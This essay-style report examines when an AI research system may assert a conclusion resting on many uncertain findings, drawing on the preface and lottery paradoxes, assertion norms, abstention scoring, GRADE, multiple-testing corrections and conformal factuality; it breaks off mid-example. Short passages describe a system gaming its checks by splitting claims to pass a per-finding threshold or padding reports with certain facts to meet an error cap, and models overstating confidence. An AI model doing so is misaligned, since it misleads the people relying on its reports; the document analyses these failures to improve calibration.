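Richard Foley reaches a similar position from John Locke's idea that to believe something is to have enough confidence in it. On this view, closure fails because confidence in each of two findings can meet the threshold for belief while confidence in both together falls below it. If the threshold is 0.95, two independent findings at 0.95 each meet it, but the chance that both are true is only about 0.90.

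David Christensen argues that the requirement of coherence should apply to degrees of belief. A system can coherently have a credence of 0.95 in each of 20 independent findings and 0.36 that all of them are true. Requiring yes-or-no beliefs to be coherent too can lead to bad decisions. If the system had to accept that all 20 findings are true, it would also have to accept that an auditor who rechecked them would find no errors, and it might advise the hospital to cancel the audit.

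For the supplier report, all three would let the system state each finding and withhold "the supplier meets all 20 requirements".

The main objection to giving up closure is that most arguments combine several premises. Suppose the hospital accepts that its insurer covers only approved pumps, and that these pumps are not approved. It follows that the insurer won't cover them, but without closure the hospital could see this and still decline to accept it. Criticism would also seem to lose force. If accepting inconsistent claims can be rational, showing that three claims in a report can't all be true might not reveal a fault in it.

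The usual reply uses Adams's result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The guaranteed certainty of the conclusion therefore falls gradually as premises are added. If each premise is 99% certain, two premises guarantee at least 98% certainty in the conclusion, five guarantee 95%, and 20 guarantee only 80%. A conclusion drawn from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise. Makinson's later paper *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* takes a similar approach, partly rehabilitating conjunction as a "lossy" rule.

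The same result also justifies most criticism of inconsistent claims. If several claims can't all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 100%. Three claims with 5% uncertainty each add up to only 15%, so anyone who is 95% sure of three incompatible claims has made a mistake and should become less sure of at least one. The reply answers the objection only for short arguments, but that seems right, since an argument from 20 slightly doubtful premises is weak.

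Makinson's own answer in 1965 was more hesitant. He distinguished between calling each belief rational and calling the whole set rational, and argued that the preface example shows only that each belief is rational. He noted the unwelcome result that the author must change some of his beliefs to have a rational set, but didn't say which ones. His later paper treats rational inconsistent belief as a real possibility and looks for criteria for when an inconsistent set is reasonable to keep. The distinction between single beliefs and the whole set suits research reports, because a hospital relies on the whole report when it buys the pumps but may rely on a single finding when it fills in an insurance form.

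### How many claims it takes

How much inconsistency the threshold view allows depends on the threshold and the number of claims. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, follow Foley and use variants of the preface and lottery paradoxes to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence.

On this approach, a lottery can measure someone's threshold. In a lottery with 20 tickets, a given ticket is 95% likely to lose, and with 19 tickets it is 94.7% likely. A person who accepts that the ticket will lose in the larger lottery but not in the smaller one must have a threshold between those two figures. More generally, someone with threshold $t$ accepts that each ticket in a lottery of $n$ tickets will lose if

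$$n \ge \frac{1}{1-t}$$

This is also the smallest number of uncertain claims that can each reach the threshold even though they can't all be true. The number is different in the preface case, because independent errors sometimes fall in the same report and leave other reports without errors.

| Threshold | Fewest uncertain claims one may accept although they can't all be true | Fewest independent findings, each exactly at the threshold, before one may accept that at least one is false |
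|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 |

A higher threshold makes contradictions rarer, but it doesn't restore closure. If the threshold is 0.99 and each of the hospital's 20 independent findings just reaches it, the chance that all are true is only 82%. Whether the system can assert several findings together depends on how far each one exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it can't assert two independent findings together if each is 95% likely, but it can assert five together if each is 99% likely.

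The threshold view does let the system accept some claims about the whole list. If the 20 findings are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the system may accept that at least 17 are true, which has a 98.4% chance, but not that at least 18 are, which has a 92.5% chance.

On this view, the system may state "The certificate is current" and "The pumps have approval" as two sentences, but may not join them with "and". This is odd, because few readers would notice the difference.

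### Keeping closure by requiring stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb has shown that closure is compatible with a close link between belief and high probability. His account starts with a list of possibilities, which for the supplier report could be every combination of true and false findings. The system selects a set of them, $W$, and believes whatever holds in every possibility in $W$. Closure follows because if A and B each hold throughout $W$, so does "A and B".

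The set must also be stable, meaning that it stays more likely than not whatever the system learns, as long as the new information $E$ is compatible with it:

$$P(W \mid E) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $W$ leaves out anything with a positive probability, this amounts to requiring that each possibility in $W$ be more probable than everything outside $W$ put together.

Thorn, a philosopher, had used an argument against closure but concedes that Leitgeb's result defeats that argument. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues have since studied how Leitgeb's stable sets relate to the conditions under which threshold beliefs are closed. So keeping closure is also a coherent option, but it has a drawback.

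The drawback appears in the lottery, where all 1,000 possibilities are equally likely, so a set that leaves out even one of them fails the test. The system may therefore believe that some ticket will win, but not that ticket 1 will lose. But if the only question is whether ticket 1 will win, there are just two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%, and the system may believe that the ticket will lose. What it may believe depends on how the question divides the possibilities, and Leitgeb accepts this dependence on context.

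For the supplier report, the result depends heavily on whether errors occur together or independently. If one report in 20 gets all 20 findings wrong and the others get them all right, the possibility that all are true has a probability of 95%. That possibility passes the test, so the system may believe every finding as well as the conjunction. If errors are independent, the same possibility has a probability of only 36%. The only stable set that excludes anything then excludes just the possibility that all 20 findings are false, so the system may believe nothing more informative than that at least one finding is true. It would have to give up the finding about the certificate, despite being 95% sure of it, because it is also considering 19 other questions.

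Adding one finding can sharply reduce what the system may believe. With 13 independent findings, the chance that all are true is 51%, so the system may believe all 13 and their conjunction. With 14, the chance is 49%, and the most the system may believe is that at least two are true.

The system can avoid this collapse by considering a coarser question, such as whether at least 17 of the 20 findings are true. It may then believe that at least 17 are true. It may also believe each finding when it considers them one at a time. But closure holds only within a single context, so those separate beliefs don't commit it to believing that all 20 are true. In practice, the hospital would get much the same report as under Kyburg's view. Leitgeb's account also allows a stricter limit than one half. This matters for safety because, with a limit of one half, the system could assert that the supplier meets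 all 20 requirements when the chance of that is only 51%.

### Denying that high probability is enough

Other philosophers reject Sufficiency. John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. He argued that in the lottery, the case for "ticket 1 will lose" faces an equally good case against it. By the same reasoning, tickets 2 to 1,000 will lose, and one ticket has to win, so ticket 1 must be the winner. The same applies to every ticket, so the arguments cancel out and one should accept none of the claims.

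The parallel argument about a report with 59 findings would be that one finding is false and the other 58 are true, so this one must be false. But if the other 58 are true, there is little reason to expect an error, so the argument undermines its own premise and the findings remain justified. *Justification and Defeat* proposes a general method for separating the two kinds of case, which Pollock built into OSCAR, a computer program for automated reasoning.

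On a related view, evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's falsehood would call for an explanation. The certificate finding passes this test because a false reading would need explaining, but the lottery claim fails it. Developers would then have a reason to care where a system's confidence comes from, since a finding would be justified if the system had checked it against the document, but not if it were backed only by a general accuracy rate.

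These views explain the lottery better than they explain the conclusion of a report. If each of the 20 findings is justified and closure holds, the system may accept that the supplier meets all 20 requirements, even though the chance that it does is 36%. A defender can reply that justification differs from probability, but a purchasing officer needs to know how often such conclusions are wrong, which on these figures is nearly two times in three.

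Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that the author has inconsistent beliefs. Clarke favours "sensitivism", the view that what a person believes depends on the context. An author can then believe a statement while working on its chapter but not while writing the preface, when they are considering the chance of error. This is a natural account of people, but it helps less with documents, because the sentence about the certificate stays the same whether the reader is checking that detail or deciding whether to trust the whole report.

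### From belief to assertion

All these replies concern what one may accept, but asserting something to someone else may require more. Timothy Williamson argues that one should assert only what one knows. If a friend flatly tells you that your lottery ticket has lost, but was relying only on the odds, you can reasonably object, even if the ticket did lose. "How do you know?" is also a normal challenge to an assertion, and "the certificate is valid, but I don't know that it is" sounds self-defeating.

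Jennifer Lackey proposes a weaker norm, that speakers should assert only what is reasonable for them to believe. In one of her examples, a teacher who believes in creationism tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but she seems to be doing nothing wrong. The example fits AI systems well because whether the assertion is proper depends on the evidence, not on whether the speaker believes it. Other philosophers require only that the claim be true, or only that the speaker believe it.

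The knowledge norm gives a strange result for "the supplier meets all 20 requirements". If any finding is false, the system doesn't know the conclusion and shouldn't assert it. But about 36% of such reports contain no errors, and in those the system might know every finding. Williamson holds that we can extend our knowledge by competent deduction, so the system could then know the conclusion too and properly assert it. However, the system can't tell whether its report contains an error, so it can't follow the norm directly when deciding what to write, even though the norm may be right about when an assertion is proper.

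On its most natural reading, Lackey's norm rules the sentence out, because it seems unreasonable to believe something with a 36% chance of being true. Someone who accepts closure for reasonable belief would have to disagree.

The two norms also differ on a conclusion that is very probable but not known, such as "at least 17 of the 20 findings are true". The 98.4% probability of this conclusion is calculated from error rates, much like the odds on a lottery ticket. Under the knowledge norm, the system shouldn't state the conclusion flatly, but it may call it very probable, because it can know the probability. Under the reasonable-belief norm, it may state the conclusion flatly if 98.4% is enough to make the belief reasonable, which depends on whether one accepts Sufficiency. "The pumps will serve the hospital well" has a probability of about 89%. The knowledge norm again allows the system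 to say only that this is probable, and so does the reasonable-belief norm if the threshold is 0.95.

Leitgeb has also proposed that someone who publishes a great many declarative sentences asserts that the vast majority of them are true, not that all of them are. In the hospital's report, the system would then be asserting something like "at least 17 of these 20 findings are true", which is well supported. It would no longer matter whether the system joined the findings with "and" or put them in separate sentences. The proposal doesn't apply to single assertions in ordinary conversation.

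This reasoning works less well for the report's conclusion. Readers will use "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" separately from the findings, so it has to meet the standard for a single assertion. If it were treated as just the twenty-first sentence, it could be one of the few false ones and the report would still be acceptable.

High-stakes answers may also need grounds that other people can inspect. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, imagines a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that even a reliable chatbot isn't entitled to answer yes or no without a "certificate of entitlement" that auditors can check and the public can contest. The argument draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that asserting a mathematical statement requires having a construction that proves it. By this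 standard, the hospital would need to see how the supplier report's conclusion follows from its findings, as well as a citation for each finding. The step from findings to conclusion is where an argument from 20 premises is weakest.

### Whether AI systems assert anything

Stating a sentence without hedges isn't enough to make it an assertion on most philosophical accounts. A person who reads a sentence aloud to test a microphone, for example, asserts nothing. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They argue that language models trained only to predict text don't meet the first requirement, and that models further trained for correctness may meet it but still can't be sanctioned.

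Sanctions work only if people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since training on human ratings shapes what they write. To show why the third is needed, they describe a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to its record, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots either.

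Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think this conclusion is too simple. Unlike thermometers, chatbots can defend a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with a toddler who is asked about the day and answers "zoo!" The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires but lacks others or has them only in part. They call the toddler's answer a proto-assertion and put what chatbots produce in the same category, though not for exactly the same reasons.

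*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. On that view, "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" isn't a claim when a model writes it, though the purchasing officer will still read it as one.

Perhaps someone other than the AI system makes the assertion. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a child whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot has no obvious counterpart to the father, because no person decides on or endorses the particular sentence. The comparison works better when an organisation adopts a system's output as its own. They discuss such a case, in which a police department uses AI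 to issue traffic fines. By the same reasoning, a purchasing officer who sends the conclusion to the hospital board under her own name asserts it and needs adequate grounds.

If the system doesn't make assertions, the norms of assertion don't apply to it, but its developer still has a duty to the people who rely on it. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree misleads its users if it is accurate only to within two degrees, and its maker is at fault even though nobody has asserted a temperature. An unqualified conclusion at the end of a report also suggests a precision that the system may not have. The developer, unlike the hospital reading a single report, can choose how the system words its conclusions and test how often such conclusions are true.

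## Rules for deciding when to assert the conclusion

A developer can set the threshold for asserting a conclusion by comparing what readers gain if it is correct with what they lose if it is wrong. Philosophers who discuss thresholds for belief usually leave the number open, but these gains and losses determine it.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a correct assertion scores 1 point, silence scores 0, and a wrong assertion loses $L$ points. If the system's credence in a conclusion is $c$, its expected score for asserting the conclusion is

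$$c - (1-c)L$$

This is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A developer who wants a threshold of $t$ therefore sets the penalty at $L = t/(1-t)$, and the expected score becomes

$$\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. With a threshold of 0.9 and independent errors, "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" has a 36% chance of being true and an expected score of −5.4. "The supplier meets at least 16 of the 20" has a 99.7% chance of being true and an expected score of +0.97. "The pumps will serve the hospital well" has about an 89% chance of being true and an expected score of −0.07, so it hardly matters whether the system states it.

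Accurate credences matter more when the threshold is high. If the system's credence is five percentage points too high, its expected score can fall by up to half a point at a threshold of 0.9 and by up to five points at 0.99.

The rule is much older than language models: C. K. Chow published a version in 1970 for machines that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Some exams work the same way. The SAT, an American university admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

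### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks don't penalize errors, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and other researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing factual errors.

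"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold in each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1. If the question states the penalty, a model can adjust its answers to it, so one model can be best at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may be best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty. The paper recommends adding these instructions to established benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

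*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same work, tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores on 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, no safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, safeguard |
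|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but with one point deducted per error, it would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5. GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both had to answer everything, so less knowledge doesn't explain its lower accuracy here.

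At least one current leaderboard, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, and refusals are not penalised. This implies that a system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, probably because it refuses most questions, so a low hallucination rate alone is a poor sign of a useful system.

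### Whether models follow a stated threshold

OpenAI says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher, objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He added that estimating confidence takes extra computing power. Xing thought the economics would be different where errors are expensive, which is closer to the hospital's situation.

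Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or missing ignores replies such as "I would guess". The 2025 version counts even a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it notes that degrees of error would be more natural. By that count, the supplier report would be an error 64% of the time, even if its conclusion were tolerant and true.

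In practice, models may not act on the threshold. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by not answering at all.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering nearly every question as the stated penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding made little difference. The two experiments used different models, questions and instructions, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

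Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, dropping any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This removed most of the loss, but answering none of the questions would have scored zero. The rule was correct, but the model's stated confidence was too high for it to work well.

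A system can abstain often without following a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, applied the threshold moderately well when Moon told it the probability that its answer was right, but barely did so when it had to estimate that probability itself.

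Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using confidence figures corrected against known answers. The small models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models scored lower at 0.75 than if they had answered nothing. A correction based on company checks may therefore not work for medical reviews.

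Training can make a model respond to an explicit confidence target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why an earlier attempt failed. The usual training method has a model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same signal whether an error loses 1 point or 9.

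He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank the rewards for high targets so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. This doesn't change the threshold, because gains and losses shrink by the same factor. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. Their larger model missed its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points over all test questions pooled, but by 36.8 points on one set of hard factual questions.

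### Five rules for a conclusion with many findings

These experiments mostly concern single answers. A research system also has to decide which number to compare with the threshold, and there are at least five candidates:

- *Per-finding threshold*: the system asserts the conclusion if every finding it rests on reaches the threshold.
- *Conclusion threshold*: the system asserts the conclusion if its credence in the conclusion itself reaches the threshold.
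- *Weakest finding*: the system uses its lowest credence in any finding as its confidence in the conclusion.
- *Product*: the system multiplies its credences in all the findings and uses the result as its confidence in the conclusion.
- *False-share cap*: the system asserts the conclusion if the expected share of false findings stays under a limit, here 10%.

The table applies these rules to the supplier report with a threshold of 0.9. Each of the 20 findings is 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent.

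| Rule | Figure the system uses | "Meets all 20" (36% likely) | "Meets at least 16" (99.7% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-finding threshold | 95% for each finding | Assert | Assert |
| Conclusion threshold | 36% or 99.7% | Withhold | Assert |
| Weakest finding | 95% | Assert | Assert |
| Product | 36% | Withhold | Withhold |
| False-share cap | 5% expected to be false | Assert | Assert |

Only the conclusion threshold gives the right answer for both sentences, because the other rules ignore what the conclusion claims. The product rule treats every conclusion as if it required all the findings to be true, so it suppresses a sentence that is almost certainly true, while the rest permit a sentence that is probably false.

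The per-finding threshold and the weakest-finding rule always give the same decision, since every finding reaches 0.9 exactly when the lowest one does. They differ if the system also prints its confidence. The weakest-finding rule would put 95% beside "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", which is the highest probability that statement could have.

A system can also get around a per-finding threshold by splitting findings into smaller claims. For example, a finding with a credence of 86% fails a 90% threshold. If the system splits it into two independent claims at 93% each, both pass, although the evidence is the same.

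The false-share cap limits errors across the whole report but doesn't protect any particular finding. Suppose 19 findings are each 99% likely to be true and the finding about regulatory approval is only 30% likely. The expected share of false findings is about 4.5%, well under the cap, even though the supplier probably lacks the one approval the hospital requires. Conformal filtering, which removes claims until a report meets a set error rate, can enforce this kind of limit or a stricter one.

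The drawback of the conclusion threshold is that the system needs a good credence in the conclusion, which is harder to get than credences in the findings. If the findings fall into four groups of five, and those in each group are right or wrong together, both sentences have an 81% chance of being true and the system should withhold both. If the developer doesn't know how errors are correlated, Adams and Levine's limit guarantees only an 80% chance that "at least 16" is true. The strongest sentence of this form with a guaranteed chance of at least 90% is "the supplier meets at least 11 of the 20 requirements", which is of little use to a pump buyer.

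### What 90% confidence in all 20 findings requires

For the conjunctive sentence to reach 0.9, each of 20 equally reliable, independent findings needs a probability of

$$0.9^{1/20} \approx 0.9947$$

or about 99.5%. Without independence, the system can divide the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the findings, which leaves 0.5% for each and again requires 99.5%. The guarantee against related errors therefore costs almost nothing extra here.

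Raising accuracy from 95% to 99.5% means removing nine out of ten errors. An independent second check that catches 90% of them would be enough, but a checker that searches the same sources will probably catch fewer. Showing that the system has reached 99.5% is also hard, because an evaluator would have to check about 600 findings, with no errors among them, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

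### Civil trials: proving each element separately

Courts have long used something like a per-finding threshold. In a civil trial, the claimant generally has to prove that each element of a claim is more likely than not, such as breach of duty, causation and damage in a negligence claim. A threshold of 50% makes sense if a mistaken win for the claimant is as bad as a mistaken win for the defendant. A court has to decide the case, so if it withholds the conclusion, the defendant wins.

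The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew attention to the resulting *conjunction problem* in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). If three independent elements are each 60% likely, the claimant has proved each one, but the chance that all three are true is only 21.6%. Each element would have to be about 79% likely for the whole claim to be more likely than not.

A court that tests each ground separately can also reject a claim that is probably valid. Suppose a claimant has two independent grounds, either of which would be enough, and each is 40% likely. The chance that at least one holds is 64%, yet the court would reject both.

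David Schwartz and Elliott Sober argued in 2017 that the conjunction problem is largely illusory, partly because the elements of a real claim are rarely independent. For example, evidence that a driver was speeding also makes it more likely that the driver caused the crash. This dependence reduces the gap but may not eliminate it.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo offer another defence. They argue that juries compare the claimant's whole account with the defendant's and choose the more plausible one, rather than assigning probabilities to elements. The defendant's account is usually a conjunction too, so both sides face the same difficulty.

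That defence doesn't work well for the supplier report. There is a 36% chance that all 20 findings are true and about a 1.9% chance that only the certificate finding is false. "All 20 are true" is 19 times as likely as that alternative, and more likely than any other specific pattern of errors, but it is still probably false. For a buyer who needs all 20 requirements met, the relevant alternative is that at least one finding is wrong, which has a 64% chance.

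### GRADE: rating by the least certain outcome

Cochrane, the World Health Organization and many other bodies rate medical evidence with GRADE, a system that uses a version of the weakest-finding rule. Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome of a treatment, such as deaths or serious bleeding, as high, moderate, low or very low. A panel writing a guideline decides which outcomes are critical to its recommendation, and the overall certainty is generally the lowest rating among them.

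A recommendation weighs benefits against harms, so excellent evidence that a drug prevents strokes doesn't justify much confidence in recommending it if nobody knows how often it causes fatal bleeding. Averaging the ratings of the evidence on each outcome would hide that gap. Multiplying them isn't possible, because "moderate" is a rank and not a probability.

Limiting the rule to critical outcomes makes it more useful. For the hospital, doubt about regulatory approval should limit the overall rating, while doubt about the casing's colour should not. However, the rule still doesn't account for how many critical findings are doubtful. If three independent findings are each 92% certain, the weakest-finding rule gives 92%, but the chance that all three are true is 78%.

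Cochrane's tool for judging bias in clinical trials also normally rates a trial by its worst area, but it partly corrects for this. Reviewers may rate a trial as high risk if several areas raise moderate concerns that together substantially lower their confidence. A research system could likewise lower its rating when several important findings are weak.

GRADE also calls for an overall rating only when someone is making a recommendation. Systematic reviewers can rate each outcome and leave a panel of experts to combine the ratings. That division of work suits medicine, where such panels exist, but a hospital purchasing officer usually doesn't have one.

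### Statistics: any false finding or a share of them

Researchers who run many statistical tests face a similar choice. Suppose a scientist tests 20 treatments that all do nothing and accepts the usual 5% chance of a false positive in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one treatment appears to work is 64%, the same as the chance of at least one error in the supplier report.

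The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate, here 5%, by the number of tests, so each of the 20 results has to meet a limit of 0.25%. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. The hospital's 99.5% requirement comes from the same division, with a permitted error rate of 10%.

This protection makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% limit has only about a 41% chance at 0.25%. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 against routine corrections of this kind, because fewer false positives mean more missed effects. In 1998, Thomas Perneger added that it is odd for the meaning of one result to depend on how many other tests the researcher ran.

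That objection is persuasive if a reader will use each result separately, because checking the insurance doesn't change how reliable the finding about the certificate is. The objection doesn't apply to correcting the claim that all 20 findings are true, since the number of findings is part of that claim.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard in 1995, the *false discovery rate*. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher announces. Their procedure ranks the $m$ results from strongest to weakest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect) satisfies

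$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the permitted share. The researcher then announces the top $k$ results. With 20 tests and a 5% cap, the strongest result on its own has to meet 0.25%, as under Bonferroni, but five results can be announced together if the fifth meets 1.25%.

Geneticists use this method widely because they may test thousands of genes and can recheck the promising ones. A few false leads waste some laboratory time, whereas a Bonferroni correction could leave them with hardly any leads. The same reasoning supports a false-share cap for a report that lists possible suppliers for further investigation, but not for one that ends in a decision to buy.

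Helmut Finner and Markus Roters showed in 2001 that a researcher can get weaker results past a limit on the false discovery rate by adding hypotheses that are sure to succeed. A research system could do this without anyone intending it. If 20 findings are each 80% likely to be true, the expected share of false ones is 20%. Adding 20 certain facts, such as the company's name and address, halves it to 10%. The report would then meet a 10% limit, but its conclusion would be no more likely to be true.

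### How stakes, reversibility and checking move the threshold

The original scoring rule gives silence a score of zero, but silence often has a cost. Let a correct conclusion be worth 1, let an error cost $L$, and let silence cost $s$. The system should assert the conclusion if its credence exceeds

$$\frac{L - s}{L + 1}$$

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the hospital's circumstances could matter.

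| Situation | Cost of an error | Cost of silence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Faulty pumps could injure patients | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The hospital can return the pumps after a trial | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The purchasing officer catches four in five errors in time | 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Silence forces the hospital to pay a consultant | 9 | 2 | 0.70 |

Higher stakes don't automatically raise the threshold. Suppose the order is ten times as large, and the gain from a correct conclusion, the loss from a wrong one and the harm from staying silent all grow tenfold. The threshold then stays the same. The threshold rises when errors become worse relative to the benefits of being right. It can fall in an emergency, when waiting is dangerous. GRADE, for example, allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence if a treatment might save patients who would otherwise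 probably die.

Errors do less harm when a decision can be reversed, provided someone notices them in time. A trial order would reveal a weak battery within weeks, but it might never reveal a gap in the liability insurance, which matters only after an accident. The threshold for asserting a conclusion should therefore depend on which errors it is likely to contain, as well as on whether the hospital can return the pumps.

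The case for relying on readers to check is weaker than it looks in the table. The figure of 0.64 holds only if the officer checks, and it leaves out the time that checking takes, which was half of the analysts' time in Tang and Carson's study. Checking takes less time if the system names the two or three findings the conclusion depends on most, because the officer can look at those instead of all 20.

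At 36%, the probability that "the supplier meets all 20 requirements" is true falls below every threshold in the table. With a penalty of 9 for an error, the penalty for silence would have to exceed 5.4 before asserting that sentence became the better choice. If the report is entirely correct, though, withholding the sentence deprives the hospital of a true and useful statement.

But the system can usually make a weaker claim, such as "at least 16" or that it found no failure in any of the 20 checks. Withholding the strong conclusion therefore loses only the difference in value between that conclusion and the best claim the system can support. That difference is small if the hospital is drawing up a shortlist but large if it has to sign a contract that day.

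The developer usually doesn't know which of these situations applies. Kalai and colleagues point out that a false statement about a lift's capacity does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym, and a general-purpose system may produce both. A research system could ask about the decision before it starts, just as it asks which requirements to check. The purchasing officer can tell the system whether the pumps are returnable and what the hospital will do if the report reaches no conclusion, even if she can't name a threshold of 0.9.

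## Removing claims until the report meets a set error rate

Once a developer has decided how often a report may contain an error, *conformal factuality* can keep the system within that rate. The method uses reports that people have already checked to find out how high a claim's score has to be, and deletes every claim that scores lower. The checked reports are needed because a model may put 0.95 beside nearly every claim, so its confidence figures aren't reliable enough on their own. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method, which builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that can guarantee an error rate for the output of almost any model.

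### Finding the cut-off

The method has five steps:

1. A language model splits each report into separate claims.
2. The system gives every claim a score. In the most successful version, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, and the score depended on how many of those answers supported the claim.
3. People label the claims in a sample of reports as true or false. For each report, the developer notes the highest score of any false claim. This is the report's own cut-off, since deleting everything at or below it would leave no false claims.
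4. The developer sorts these cut-offs and picks one that would have been high enough for most of the sample.
5. In every new report, the system deletes all claims at or below the chosen cut-off and joins the rest into readable text.

For $n$ labelled reports with cut-offs $\tau_1$ to $\tau_n$ and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the chosen cut-off is

$$\hat{\tau} = \text{the } k\text{-th smallest of } \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n, \quad \text{where } k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

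The brackets mean rounding up, and statisticians call the result the $k/n$ quantile of the cut-offs.

Suppose the developer has ten labelled supplier reports. Four contain no false claims, so their cut-off is 0. In the other six, the highest-scoring false claims score 0.35, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.91. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 findings in a new report might remain.

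| Permitted error rate | Rank of the cut-off | Cut-off | Findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6th of 10 | 0.48 | 18 |
| 20% | 9th of 10 | 0.74 | 13 |
| 10% | 10th of 10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 5% | 11th of 10 | None | 0 |

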